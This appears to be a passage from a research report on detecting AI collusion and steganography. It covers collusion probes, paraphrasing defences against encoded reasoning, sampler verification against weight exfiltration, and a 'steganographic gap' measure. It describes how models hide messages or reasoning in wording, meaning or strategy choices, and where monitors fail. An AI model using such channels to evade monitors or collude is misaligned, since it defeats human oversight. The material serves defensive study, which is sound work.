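In most of these tests, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent decided. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. They reused the NARCBench committee scenarios, mainly with the open model Qwen3-14B.

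A probe trained by the NARCBench method did no better than chance at distinguishing colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. Another published type of detector, which flags agents whose activations differ from normal, flagged 88% of colluders but also 85% of refusers.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe, with refusers among its honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly, partly because each refuser's prompt contained an extra sentence saying that the agent had declined. They removed the instruction, the extra sentence and the private messages, and ran the model again on the same public messages. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less in three repetitions, to 0.75 on a code review task and to 0.80 and 0.77 with two larger models. The instruction therefore accounts for most but not all of the signal.

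Removing part of the prompt gives the probe unfamiliar activations, which could lower its accuracy for unrelated reasons. A different comparison avoids this problem. When agents received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target, the probe still flagged 59% of cases, compared with 90% when agents acted on the instruction.

Two other features of the standard tests make detectors look better than they are. If researchers run a detector after a committee votes, it can use the outcome. A rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote and detected nothing before it. Comparisons between probes and monitors that read text can also be misleading, because a probe can win without picking up much about collusion when the text contains little evidence of it. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public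 before the vote. The best detector Mohsin and Rahman could build from members' public positions caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate.

Mohsin and Rahman did not repeat the blackjack experiment with refusers. The colluders in that experiment also had an instruction and a private discussion in their context, so the near-perfect scores may come partly from that text rather than from the act of signalling.

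### Evidence of the decision itself

To isolate the decision to collude, Mohsin and Rahman instructed agents to collude but told them they could choose whether to comply. A probe trained to distinguish the agents that joined from those that refused can't rely on the instruction, because both groups received it. On colluders and refusers from the main experiment, with the instruction removed, this probe still had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the other probe. The activations therefore contain some information about the decision.

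They also trained the aim into the model's weights, so that no prompt mentioned collusion. The earlier probe distinguished these agents from agents with harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995), which is encouraging for overseers worried about aims acquired in training. However, at the threshold set on the main experiment, the probe also flagged 21% of the groups with harmless fine-tuning. The probe trained on free choices had no false positives but detected only 14% of the colluding groups.

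Mohsin and Rahman interpret the probes as mostly detecting an active aim that the agent hasn't refused, whether that aim came from a prompt or from training. An intervention supports this. When they removed the probe's direction from colluders' activations, the success rate of collusion fell from 41% to 26%, while removing a random direction didn't lower it. But adding the direction to refusers didn't make them collude. The model seems to use this direction when it colludes, though something else determines whether it colludes.

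A probe that detects instructions is still useful when the overseer can't see them, for example if an attacker has hidden one in a document that an agent read. But it provides poor evidence of collusion, because an agent that received such an instruction and ignored it would trigger the probe too. All these methods also need every agent's activations, which an overseer can't get for agents that other companies run.

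### How many alarms would be real

At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best version of the probe trained on free choices caught 45% of collusion attempts. Its AUROC for whole committees was 0.91, but the probe's usefulness depends on how common collusion is.

Suppose that one episode in a thousand involves collusion. Among 100,000 episodes, 100 are collusive and the probe catches 45 of them. It also raises a false alarm in 1% of the 99,900 honest episodes, which is 999. The share of alarms that are real is

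$$\frac{45}{45 + 999} \approx 4.3\%.$$

An automatic penalty for every alarm would therefore punish 22 honest groups for each colluding one. The probe is more useful for choosing which episodes to investigate, because collusion would be 43 times as common among the alarms as in a random sample. Investigating only the alarms would still miss more than half of the collusion.

With a stricter threshold, a larger share of the alarms are real, but the probe catches fewer attempts. At 0.1% false alarms, it caught 24% of attempts. In the same 100,000 episodes, it would raise 24 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so 19% would be real, but 76 of the 100 colluding groups would go undetected. More training examples of the same kind didn't improve the probe. Mohsin and Rahman suspect that it is limited by the signal at this size of model and by the honest examples they used for comparison.

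An overseer can also collect evidence over several episodes. Rose and colleagues describe a method that starts with a value of 1 and, in its simplest form, multiplies it after each observation by

$$\frac{\text{probability of the observation if the group is colluding}}{\text{probability of the observation if the group is honest}}.$$

For an honest group, the expected value stays at 1, and the chance that the value ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The overseer can therefore check after every round and stop at 100 without raising the false alarm rate above 1%. Rose and colleagues leave large-scale tests of this method to future work.

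With the probe above, an alarm is $0.45/0.01 = 45$ times as likely for a colluding group as for an honest one. If the same group set off a second, independent alarm, the chance that it was colluding would rise from 4.3% to about 67%. But the alarms would probably not be independent, because the probe's worst false alarms came from honest agents that coordinated in private, and such a group is likely to set it off again.

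## Rewriting text to destroy hidden content

An overseer can stop a hidden message without finding it, most commonly by paraphrasing the text. A second model that the overseer trusts (the paraphraser) rewrites the untrusted model's text in different words, and only the new version goes to the receiver, such as another agent. If the text is part of the untrusted model's own chain of thought, the model continues from a paraphrase of what it has written so far. In that case, the system also has to discard the key-value cache for the original text, because the model could otherwise still use the information stored there about the original wording.

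Suppose a model writes a guide to Lisbon in which "begin" means yes and "start" means no. A paraphraser without access to the code might still erase the hidden bit by writing that the tour "sets off" from a church.

### Meaning and wording

The chain rule for entropy makes it clear what rewriting can and can't remove. Let $T$ be the exact text and $M$ its meaning. The text determines the meaning, so

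$$H(T) = H(M) + H(T \mid M).$$

Here $H(M)$ is the uncertainty about what the text will say, and $H(T \mid M)$ is the uncertainty about how it will say it.

For example, suppose a guide could open with any of four equally likely sights, and each opening could be worded in 1,024 equally likely ways. The opening then has $2 + 10 = 12$ bits of entropy. An ideal paraphraser works out which sight the opening describes and picks one of the 1,024 wordings at random. This destroys anything hidden in the ten bits of wording, but a sender can still transmit two bits through the choice of sight.

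More generally, the ideal paraphraser's output $T'$ depends on the original text only through its meaning. For any secret $X$, this gives

$$I(X;T') \le I(X;M) \le H(M),$$

so no code based on wording can get through, however clever it is.

Real paraphrasers are less thorough and tend to keep names, numbers and the order of the points. They can also change the wording in a way that a receiver can undo. For example, if a paraphraser turned every numbered list into a bulleted one and vice versa, the choice of list style would still carry one bit. To remove that bit, the paraphraser has to choose the style at random or always use the same one.

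### A model that hides one step in its opening sentence

In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) trained a model to hide a step of its reasoning and then developed a way to measure defences.

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered political questions and was rewarded in training for agreeing with the user. Users indicated their politics only indirectly, by giving their year of birth and saying whether they liked the president who was elected when they were a certain age. To agree with the user, the model had to work out the year of the election and then who won it.

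When the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer immediately, it agreed with the user only 54% of the time. Another version learned to open its answer with one of 18 bland sentences, one for each election from 1952 to 2020. The sentence for 1972 was "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand." This version agreed with the user about 80% of the time, although its answers never mentioned an election.

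A version trained to open with a random choice from the same sentences did no better than the one that answered immediately, so the extra words alone don't explain the gain. In two of six training runs, however, the model didn't learn to use the sentences accurately, even though the researchers had supplied the code and 2,000 worked examples.

Roger and Greenblatt call this encoded reasoning. In this report's terms, it is a very small case of steganographic reasoning, because the text looks innocent. It needs only one hidden step, which fits Schulz and colleagues' later finding that models struggle with longer hidden calculations.

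### How much gets through a paraphraser

To test paraphrasing, Roger and Greenblatt built the strongest hiding schemes they could, using ordinary programs that could call language models, rather than relying on what models had learned to hide. If these schemes are at least as good as anything a model would learn, the amount of information they get past the paraphraser is an upper limit on what the model could send.

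In each test, an encoder answered a question and hid a random message of $n$ bits in the answer. The paraphraser rewrote the answer, and a decoder that knew the scheme tried to recover the message. A judge rated the answer before and after rewriting to check whether the defence had made it worse.

Suppose the decoder recovers the whole message with probability $f$ and otherwise learns nothing except that it was wrong. The capacity is then

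$$C = n - h(f) - (1-f)\log_2(2^n-1),$$

where $h(f) = -f\log_2 f - (1-f)\log_2(1-f)$ is the entropy of whether the decoder succeeds.

For a four-bit message, a decoder that guesses is right one time in 16, which gives a capacity of zero. A decoder that is right half the time gives about 1.05 bits. The formula underestimates capacity if the decoder sometimes recovers part of a message, but two other estimates led to similar conclusions.

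The researchers tried six schemes on open-ended instructions and mathematics questions. Two came from watermarking, which marks a model's text by slightly changing its token probabilities, and four used prompts. The researchers used GPT-3.5-Turbo for the paraphrasing and the stronger GPT-4 for most of the prompted answers.

Some schemes could hide several bits in an answer without noticeably harming it. Paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Answers from the open model Llama 2 had an average entropy of 521 bits on the mathematics questions and 783 bits on the instructions, so what survived paraphrasing was well under 1% of the theoretical capacity.

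Paraphrasing worked better when the paraphraser was given the original question and told to keep only what was relevant. In one scheme, the model began its answer by stating a made-up age that stood for the message. A paraphraser may keep the age if it is given only the answer, but can drop it if it is also given a question about algebra.

Some messages get through whole, so the low average can be misleading. If a 30-bit message survives 7% of the time, the formula gives a capacity of only 1.7 bits, but the receiver sometimes gets all 30. In one test, the hidden message was the name of an imaginary town in a short story, and the paraphraser kept the name. A separate check for suspicious text can catch blatant cases like this, but a version of the scheme that avoided the most suspicious answers still got an average of 2 bits through.

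### What three bits per kilobyte would allow

A kilobyte of English is roughly 250 tokens. At just under one bit per token, Fleshman's undetectable messages would carry about 240 bits per kilobyte. A limit of 3 bits per kilobyte cuts that to about an eightieth.

The total can still be significant for an agent that works for days. A one-megabyte transcript, or around 250,000 tokens, could carry 3,000 bits, which is 375 characters of plain text. A 256-bit cryptographic key would fit in 85 kilobytes of transcript. These amounts are far too small for a copy of the model's weights or a long technical document, but enough for a password or short instructions.

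An overseer could also limit how much text an agent reads at once. An agent that sees only 100 kilobytes at a time could recover no more than about 300 hidden bits from that text. This helps against plans that need detailed instructions, but not when agents have already agreed on a plan and need just one bit as a signal to start. The acceptable rate of hidden communication therefore depends on the harm, and developers could estimate it by testing how few bits a group of agents needs to exchange to carry out a dangerous task.

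Paraphrasing should work better against hidden reasoning than against hidden messages. A sender can repeat a message until it gets through, but a model that reasons step by step needs each result to work out the next. If each hidden value has a 90% chance of surviving paraphrasing, all the values in a 20-step calculation survive only $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ of the time. Roger and Greenblatt conclude that encoded reasoning would be mostly useless if text could carry only 3 bits of hidden information per kilobyte.

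That conclusion assumes their schemes are as good as a model's would be. They didn't train the encoder against the paraphraser, and agents that practise against rewriting can do better. By the formula above, such agents in Dineen and colleagues' experiment still got about 0.8 to 1.3 bits through in a single short summary. *Hidden in Plain Text*, by Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, describes emergent codes that, after optimisation, could also survive paraphrasing. The figure of 3 bits per kilobyte therefore applies to particular schemes from 2023 and doesn't establish an upper limit for current models.

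### Paraphrasing as a test

Rewriting can also show whether a model depends on hidden content. If a model stores intermediate results in its choice of words, rewording its chain of thought should make its answers worse. If its accuracy stays the same, the wording held little that the model needed for the task.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They reworded the beginning of each chain of thought and let the model continue from there. They left the ending alone because it usually states the answer. They didn't give the paraphraser the question, so it was unlikely to improve the solution. The model's accuracy was almost the same with the original and reworded text.

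This was weak evidence for most of the tasks, because the model hardly needed its chain of thought and there was little gain that the wording could have caused. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 15 points on algebra problems but by less than 5 points on the other seven sets, and lowered it on one of them. The typical chain was also only about four sentences long.

Anthropic published a more demanding test in 2025, in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased 10,000 correct solutions to mathematics problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, using rules that standardised the style. Anthropic then fine-tuned one copy of the base model, which had not yet had the reasoning training, on the paraphrases and another on the originals, and compared the two.

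The two copies were about equally accurate on a standard set of competition problems. Unlike in the 2023 test, the reasoning clearly mattered. Models trained to answer without reasoning did poorly, and so did models trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering.

The comparison would be reassuring even if the paraphraser had done a poor job. The researcher who ran the test argued that it must have broken at least a fifth of any link between wording and later reasoning. If so, the hidden part could account for at most five times the observed difference in accuracy, or about 7 percentage points, while written reasoning as a whole added more than 50. This estimate is rough because it assumes each part of the hidden reasoning contributed equally, and the researcher acknowledged that the true relationship may be more complicated.

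Anthropic tried a method similar to paraphrasing the reasoning while the model is writing it, but found the results hard to interpret. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without any rewriting, lowered its accuracy by 7%. A drop after paraphrasing might therefore be due only to the unfamiliar format. For the same reason, unchanged accuracy is much more informative in these tests than a decline.

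Training a new model avoids the distraction, but the new model might learn a reworded version of the code. The result is also limited because the Claude model had plenty of room to reason, which put it under little pressure to pack extra information into its words, and because Anthropic tested only mathematics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier model from the same company, might also have preserved some habits the two models share, although the author thought this unlikely.

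A model can pass a paraphrase test based on accuracy and still have a hidden channel. A message intended for another agent doesn't help the sender solve a mathematics problem, so removing the message doesn't lower the sender's score. The test also misses information in the meaning of the text, because the paraphraser preserves that meaning.

### Choices that survive a faithful rewrite

Meaning can carry a lot of information when several answers are equally good. A programmer can often choose between two algorithms, and a novelist can choose among thousands of plots. *Hand and Brain*, a 2026 conference paper by Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues, calls the use of such choices to send messages agentic steganography. The researchers point out that this information is part of $H(M)$, so a paraphraser that works properly will preserve it.

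In the packing task from Schulz and colleagues' experiments, for example, a paraphraser can reword the list of packed items, but it can't replace one item with another without changing the solution.

Krzyzanowski and colleagues built four systems. One was a synthetic model of mathematics solutions, in which they could calculate the channel capacity exactly. The other three were language models with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to carry messages in the perspective of a summary, the strategy of a Python program or the narrative style of a short story. Paraphrasing did not remove the message in any case where they could measure its effect.

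Their defence takes the choice away from the untrusted model, which they call the brain, and gives it to a smaller, trusted model called the hand. Whenever the brain reaches a decision in its reasoning, the hand writes the first few tokens of the next passage, and the brain continues from there. For example, the hand might write "We can solve this by induction", and the brain would then work out the proof. The hand was never given the secret, so its choice can't depend on the secret and no longer carries the message.

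In the synthetic mathematics system, rewriting reduced the hidden channel's capacity from 2.13 to 0.08 bits per decision, with a task accuracy of 0.96. The result held for four hands and for five ways of grouping solutions by strategy. However, the researchers knew the code, which made it easier to find the decisions that mattered.

The results for the three trained language models are less clear. The defence introduced errors into the hidden messages and slightly reduced task accuracy, but a channel with errors can still carry information. If each hidden bit has a 10% chance of being flipped, an error-correcting code can still send about 0.53 bits of information per hidden bit. This amount falls to zero only as the error rate approaches 50%.

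The method may also work less well on harder tasks. A weak hand may propose a poor strategy, and a brain that is free to change its mind could replace it with its own, perhaps for good reasons. If the overseer allows this, the brain's choice of strategy can carry information again. If the overseer forbids it, the system may do worse on the problems for which the developer most needs the stronger model.

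A paraphraser can also change certain features of the meaning as well as the wording. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) found that telling a paraphraser which pattern to look for lowered the accuracy of hidden messages by 58 to 72 percentage points compared with ordinary paraphrasing, but this was not a complete defence.

### Costs and lost detail

Paraphrasing adds little cost if the paraphraser is much cheaper than the model whose output it rewrites. At October 2023 prices, using GPT-3.5-Turbo to rewrite GPT-4's output added about 5% to the cost. The delay was a bigger problem because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only about twice as fast as GPT-4, so users had to wait about 50% longer.

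The loss of quality depends on the task. On the mathematics questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's paraphrases kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo's own answers. They were also better than new explanations that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote with GPT-4's final answer as a hint. This suggests that a weaker model can pass on a stronger model's insights. But the judge rated only how good the working looked, not whether the final answer was correct. On the open-ended instructions, paraphrasing reduced performance by about 8%, and losses would probably be larger for poetry or careful editing, where the exact wording matters more.

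A paraphraser can also change a text's factual claims. In one of Roger and Greenblatt's examples, the original answer multiplied 1/52 by 1/4 and got 1/20. The paraphraser changed the result to 1/208, which is correct. An overseer who read only the new version wouldn't know that the model had made a mistake, so the overseer should keep the original text and monitor it too, even if the receiver never sees it.

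Much of the text that agents work with can't be reworded, because a file path, a line of code or a password won't work if it is changed. These exact details can carry hidden information and are hard to remove. In an extreme case, a program might need a large prime number but not a particular one, so the choice of prime could encode a message. A paraphraser might recognise this possibility but be unable to generate a suitable replacement.

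### Who can be the paraphraser

The paraphraser has to be capable enough to interpret the text, but not so similar to the untrusted model that it detects a hidden message and preserves it. Roger and Greenblatt therefore recommend a weaker model. However, a weaker model may be unable to determine, for example, whether two function calls in a program can be swapped safely. If it keeps their order, that order can carry a bit of hidden information, and if it swaps them, it might break the program.

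One remedy is to make the original text easier to rewrite. A developer could require agents to use standard examples, take prime numbers from a common library and follow coding rules that leave fewer choices. An automated judge could then mark down text that doesn't comply. These requirements shrink $H(M)$ as well as $H(T \mid M)$, because the agent has fewer options for what to do. They could also discourage good but unusual solutions.

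Training the paraphraser may also help. Anwar and colleagues found that this narrowed the steganographic gap, which is how much more a text helps an agent who can decode it (the receiver) than one who can't (the overseer). The gap can narrow because the receiver learns less or because the overseer learns more.

Rewriting text to remove hidden content becomes harder as the capability gap widens between the most capable models and the models that developers trust. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were only one generation apart. If the best trusted model can't follow a frontier model's reasoning, it can't reliably separate the meaning from the wording. The developer would then have to accept worse answers or leave more of the original text unchanged.

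### Checking the sampler's random choices

Another defence shrinks the channel without changing any text. The undetectable schemes described earlier need control of the sampler, the program that picks each token. A developer can remove most of that control by fixing the sampler's random numbers in advance and checking afterwards that it used them.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, show how to do this for a common sampling method. The model gives each possible token $i$ a score $\ell_i$, and the sampler adds a random number $g_i$, multiplied by a setting $T$ called the temperature. It then picks the token with the highest total,

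$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i.$$

The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the seed and the model can repeat the calculation.

Suppose the model gives "church" a probability of 1/2 and "café" and "market" 1/4 each. Their natural-log scores are −0.69, −1.39 and −1.39. If $T = 1$ and the seed produces the random numbers 0.2, 1.5 and 0.1, adding these to the scores gives totals of −0.49, 0.11 and −1.29, so the sampler must write "café". A server that wrote "market" to send a message would be choosing a token whose total is 1.40 below that of "café". "Market" is an ordinary word here, so no test of the text alone would flag it, but a check using the seed would.

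The check can't require every token to match exactly because different computers round differently. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which the same model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though the sampler always chose the most probable token. But rounding changes the chosen token only when the two highest totals are almost equal. In Karvonen and colleagues' own experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives.

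If 2% of tokens allow a free choice between two options, the sampler can send at most 0.02 bits per token on average, or about 5 bits per kilobyte. This is close to what Roger and Greenblatt measured after paraphrasing, but verification doesn't reduce the quality of the text. It also takes relatively little compute, since the verifier can process a finished text in one pass and need only check a random selection of outputs.

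In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) applied this to the theft of model weights. Their attacker controls the server that runs the model and tries to hide the weights in the model's replies to users. For an open model with 30 billion parameters, they estimated that checking would cut the information the attacker could send to less than 0.5% of what it would be without checking, with a false alarm rate below 1%. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The estimate assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the logs, predict which outputs the verifier will check or use another channel, such as the timing of replies.

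This method protects against a server that tampers with the model's output, but Rinberg and colleagues note that it doesn't cover a model that leaks information as part of its intended behaviour. The verifier runs the same weights, so if the model makes "café" almost certain in order to send a message, the verifier will also calculate a high probability for that word. Paraphrasing can remove the word whether it came from the server or the model. A developer who uses both defences should check the paraphraser's sampler too, because an attacker who controlled it could put a new message into the rewritten text.

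## Measuring a hidden channel by who benefits from it

Anwar and colleagues propose looking for a hidden channel by measuring how much a text helps different readers. Simmons's prisoners wrote to each other because they wanted to escape, so a secret message that helped nobody would have been pointless. If only some readers can decode part of a text, it should help them more than it helps equally capable readers who can't. Paraphrasing and sampler checks can narrow a hidden channel, but they don't reveal whether there was one. Comparing the text with innocent samples doesn't reveal this either if nobody can certify what innocent reasoning looks like.

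The test compares a receiver that may know the code with a sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know it. When the text is a model's own chain of thought, the model is both sender and receiver.

### Usable information

Suppose a company encrypts each customer's answer to a four-option question with the same key and saves it as a file. If the four answers are equally common, each has 2 bits of entropy. Every file corresponds to exactly one answer, so Shannon's mutual information between the file and the answer is the full 2 bits. A clerk needs the key to recover the answer and can only guess without it.

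Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that distinguishes between the two clerks. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of decoders that a reader is able to use. Each decoder $f$ takes a text $Z$ and assigns a probability to every possible value of the unknown $Y$. The uncertainty that remains after reading $Z$ is the lowest average loss that any decoder in the set can reach:

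$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 f[Z](Y)\bigr].$$

The usable information is the difference that reading the text makes,

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z),$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for no text. The clerk without the key can do no better than give each answer a probability of 1/4, with or without the file. Both terms are then 2 bits and the usable information is zero. For the clerk with the key, the second term is zero and the usable information is 2 bits.

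The set $\mathcal{V}$ must include decoders that ignore the text, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information is the same as Shannon's measure. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the example of a set that contains only linear predictors. With such a set, a representation can contain a lot of information but very little that is usable, as when it stores two rare features in a single dimension.

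Processing a text can't increase its Shannon mutual information with a secret, which is why an ideal paraphraser puts a firm limit on how much gets through. But processing can increase usable information. As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out, decrypting a text makes more of its information usable. If the first clerk decrypts the files before passing them on, the second clerk's usable information rises from 0 to 2 bits.

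### From prediction to success at a task

This version of the measure requires every reader to state probabilities. Comparisons of those probabilities between different language models are unreliable, partly because they depend on each model's style. An overseer usually cares more about whether a reader gets something right, so Anwar and colleagues replace the loss with a utility function $u$ that scores the reader's response. Let $X$ be the task and $d$ a decoder that produces a response. The best average score with the text is

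$$U_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, Z) = \sup_{d \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(Y, d[X, Z])\bigr],$$

and the reader's gain from the text is

$$I^u_{\mathcal{V}} = U_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, Z) - U_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $u$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the gain is the improvement in accuracy. The original measure is the special case in which the response is a probability distribution and $u$ is its logarithmic score.

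### The steganographic gap

The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's:

$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}.$$

Suppose both agents answer 50% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly without the text. With it, the receiver gets 90% right and the sentinel 60%. Their gains are 40 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap,

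$$\widetilde{\Delta} = \frac{I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}} = \frac{40 - 10}{40} = 0.75.$$

Three quarters of what the receiver gained from the text was unavailable to the sentinel. A value of 0 means that both gained equally, and 1 means that only the receiver gained.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the text looks odd, so even a perfectly secure scheme can produce a gap. The size of the gap depends more on how useful the hidden information is for the task than on how much of it there is. One bit that decides the answer can produce a large gap, while a long message with no bearing on the task produces none. This makes the measure suitable for an overseer who worries about harm.

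The definition also covers things that most people wouldn't call steganography. A report in French has a positive gap if the receiver reads French and the sentinel doesn't, even though nobody has disguised anything. Anwar and colleagues use "steganographic" and "encoded" reasoning interchangeably, so a positive gap is evidence of a channel hidden from a particular sentinel. Whether the text is disguised needs a separate check.

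### Tests with known codes

Current models are poor at hiding their reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues mostly tested the measure on codes they supplied. In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-14B wrote reasoning for school mathematics, general knowledge and coin-flip puzzles. The receiver saw the original reasoning, while the sentinel saw a version in which each word had some chance of being encoded in ROT-13. When the sentinel was an identical model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words encoded to 1 with all words encoded.

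A more realistic test used two models trained to track a coin in code words and a third with no training in any code. The first model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The second had a larger codebook, which added "East" for heads and "West" for tails.

| Receiver's code | Sentinel's code | Receiver's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four words | None | 52 points | 0.92 |
| Four words | Two words | 52 points | 0.29 |
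| Four words | Four words | 52 points | about 0 |
| Two words | None | 50 points | 0.70 |

The gaps in the second and last rows were very different, even though the sentinel was missing two words in both. Presumably a model that can already interpret "Sun" and "Moon" can infer what "East" means from its place in the reasoning. An overseer therefore can't predict the gap by counting missing words and has to measure how much the text helps the sentinel.

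The gap can also shrink because the sentinel gets better at decoding the text. This happened when the researchers made ordinary Qwen models reason for longer about the two-word code before answering. The models also stated the code correctly more often in their reasoning, so the improvement evidently came from decoding the text and not just from better guessing.

A paraphraser can also help. The team trained a small one to reduce the gap on text in the four-word code, penalizing it whenever the receiver's answer changed. It nearly eliminated the gap by raising the sentinel's gain while the receiver's stayed the same, so it was translating the code rather than erasing it. The clerk's decryption had the same effect, but the paraphraser did this without being given the key.

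Anwar and others have since worked on training the original model to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a reward that requires neither labels nor a monitor and favors reasoning with high mutual information about the model's own output. Mutual information alone doesn't distinguish plain English from a consistent private code, so the method's safeguard against new private meanings is important.

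### A code that everyone can read

Anwar and colleagues also tested a case in which the gap should be zero. They adapted a 2025 experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which a model summarises a loan application and then uses its own summary to decide on the loan. The training data was biased so that English applicants were always refused and Welsh applicants always accepted. The applicants' finances predicted the outcome only 70% of the time.

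The team rewarded the model for a negative tone about English applicants and a positive one about Welsh applicants, and penalised any mention of nationality. The model reached about 90% accuracy on the loan decisions, so the summaries clearly carried some information. But the untrained base model was also right 88% of the time when it read the same summaries, since any capable reader can tell that a gloomy summary points to a refusal.

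The normalised gap was −1 because the sentinel gained twice as much as the receiver. Both ended at 88%, but the receiver gained 11 points, so it started at about 77% and the sentinel at about 66%. A negative gap can therefore reflect the sentinel's lower starting point and needn't mean that it understood the text better.

Neither model could name the applicant's nationality from the summary, although the trained model had learned to write differently for each one. A model may be unable to state what its own text encodes, and an overseer who asked only about nationality would have found nothing. In Farquhar and colleagues' original experiment, much longer training replaced the open code with a private one, and a gap appeared.

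### Six ways to hide a nationality

In a further loan experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-30B both to write summaries that encoded nationality and to decide loans from such summaries, with a separate version for each of six codes. This time English applicants were always accepted and Welsh ones always refused. All six receivers reached 100% accuracy.

The sentinel learned to decide loans from 1,500 ordinary summaries with no code in them. On new ordinary summaries it was right 68.2% of the time, close to the 70% maximum possible from the finances. The receiver and sentinel both had only the summary, so the team measured the gap as the difference between their accuracies. The team then measured it again after a light paraphrase, based on the instructions Anthropic used in its test, and after a much heavier one.

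| What differed by nationality | Sentinel's accuracy | Gap, in points | After light paraphrase | After heavy paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or small letters in headings | 48% | 52 | 51 | 13 |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 66% | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 73% | 28 | 12 | −32 |
| Active or passive voice | 74% | 27 | −23 | −21 |
| Neutral or sceptical summary, the latter with invented risks | 52% | 48 | 47 | 42 |
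| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 72% | 28 | 29 | 30 |

All six codes produced a gap of between 27 and 52 points. The last two hide information in the meaning of the text, so a paraphrase test would have missed them. After heavy paraphrasing, the receiver was still right 95% of the time with the invented risks and 100% of the time with the slanted readings. A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing is also hard to interpret, because it could come from the loss of the code or from damage to the content. A model that compared the originals with the heavy paraphrases found that 16% of the paraphrases had lost or changed relevant information. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount.

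Negative values in the table come from receivers that still relied on a broken code. After the light paraphrase, a receiver that looked for active or passive sentences was right only half the time, while the sentinel still judged the finances. With the "employment" and "job" code, the heavy paraphrase lowered the receiver's accuracy to 38%, which is worse than chance. Reversing every decision would have raised its accuracy to 62%, so the paraphraser had scrambled the code but left some of its information intact.

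These results show that the measure works when researchers know a code exists and what it conceals. The researchers designed the task so that knowing nationality added about 30 points of accuracy, and they had trained the receivers to read it. Finding an unknown code with an unknown purpose is much harder.

### How a poor sentinel inflated the gap

Four of the gaps were close to the expected 30 points. The other two were much larger because the sentinel had fallen to roughly chance.

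For the code in the headings, unfamiliar style inflated the gap. The sentinel had learned from short summaries in bullet points, but the encoded ones were long and full of hedging, and it accepted nearly everyone, whatever their finances. When the team had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%. This cut the gap from 52 points to about 35, so about a third of the original gap was not due to hidden content.

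Rewriting didn't help with the invented risks. Those summaries contained all the real finances but also cited missing collateral or credit history, which the application form never asked for. The receiver interpreted these risks as code for "Welsh", while the sentinel treated them as real. Anwar and colleagues therefore think the gap of almost 50 points is real, because the text misled only the sentinel. One could object that the definition uses the *best* decoder available to the sentinel, and a better one might have learned to disregard the invented risks without knowing the code.

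The researchers could recognise the problem because they had built the task and knew that an honest reader should be right about 70% of the time. In ordinary use, an overseer wouldn't have that figure. If the overseer fails to elicit the sentinel's full ability, the gap between sentinel and receiver will suggest a hidden channel where there is none, while the same failure with the receiver will cause a real channel to be missed.

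### Finding an equal that doesn't know the code

A sentinel that is less capable than the receiver can produce the same gap as a hidden code. In the example with a gap of 30 points, the text might be a readable proof that the receiver can follow and the sentinel can't. A weaker sentinel can also make the gap too low. When a 3-billion-parameter model was the sentinel in the ROT-13 test, the gap was negative at low levels of encoding, because the weaker model had more to learn from the readable reasoning than the receiver did.

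A copy of the receiver would be a sentinel of equal ability, but it would also know the code. In the coin experiment, the gap between identical models was about zero even with four code words. Close relatives can have the same problem. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher about a secret in a program, then compared how well it and other models could extract the secret. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on the more capable GPT-5. The GPT-4.1 sentinels may have been similar enough to the receiver to decode part of the cipher, although the researchers also suggest that stricter safeguards may have hindered GPT-5.

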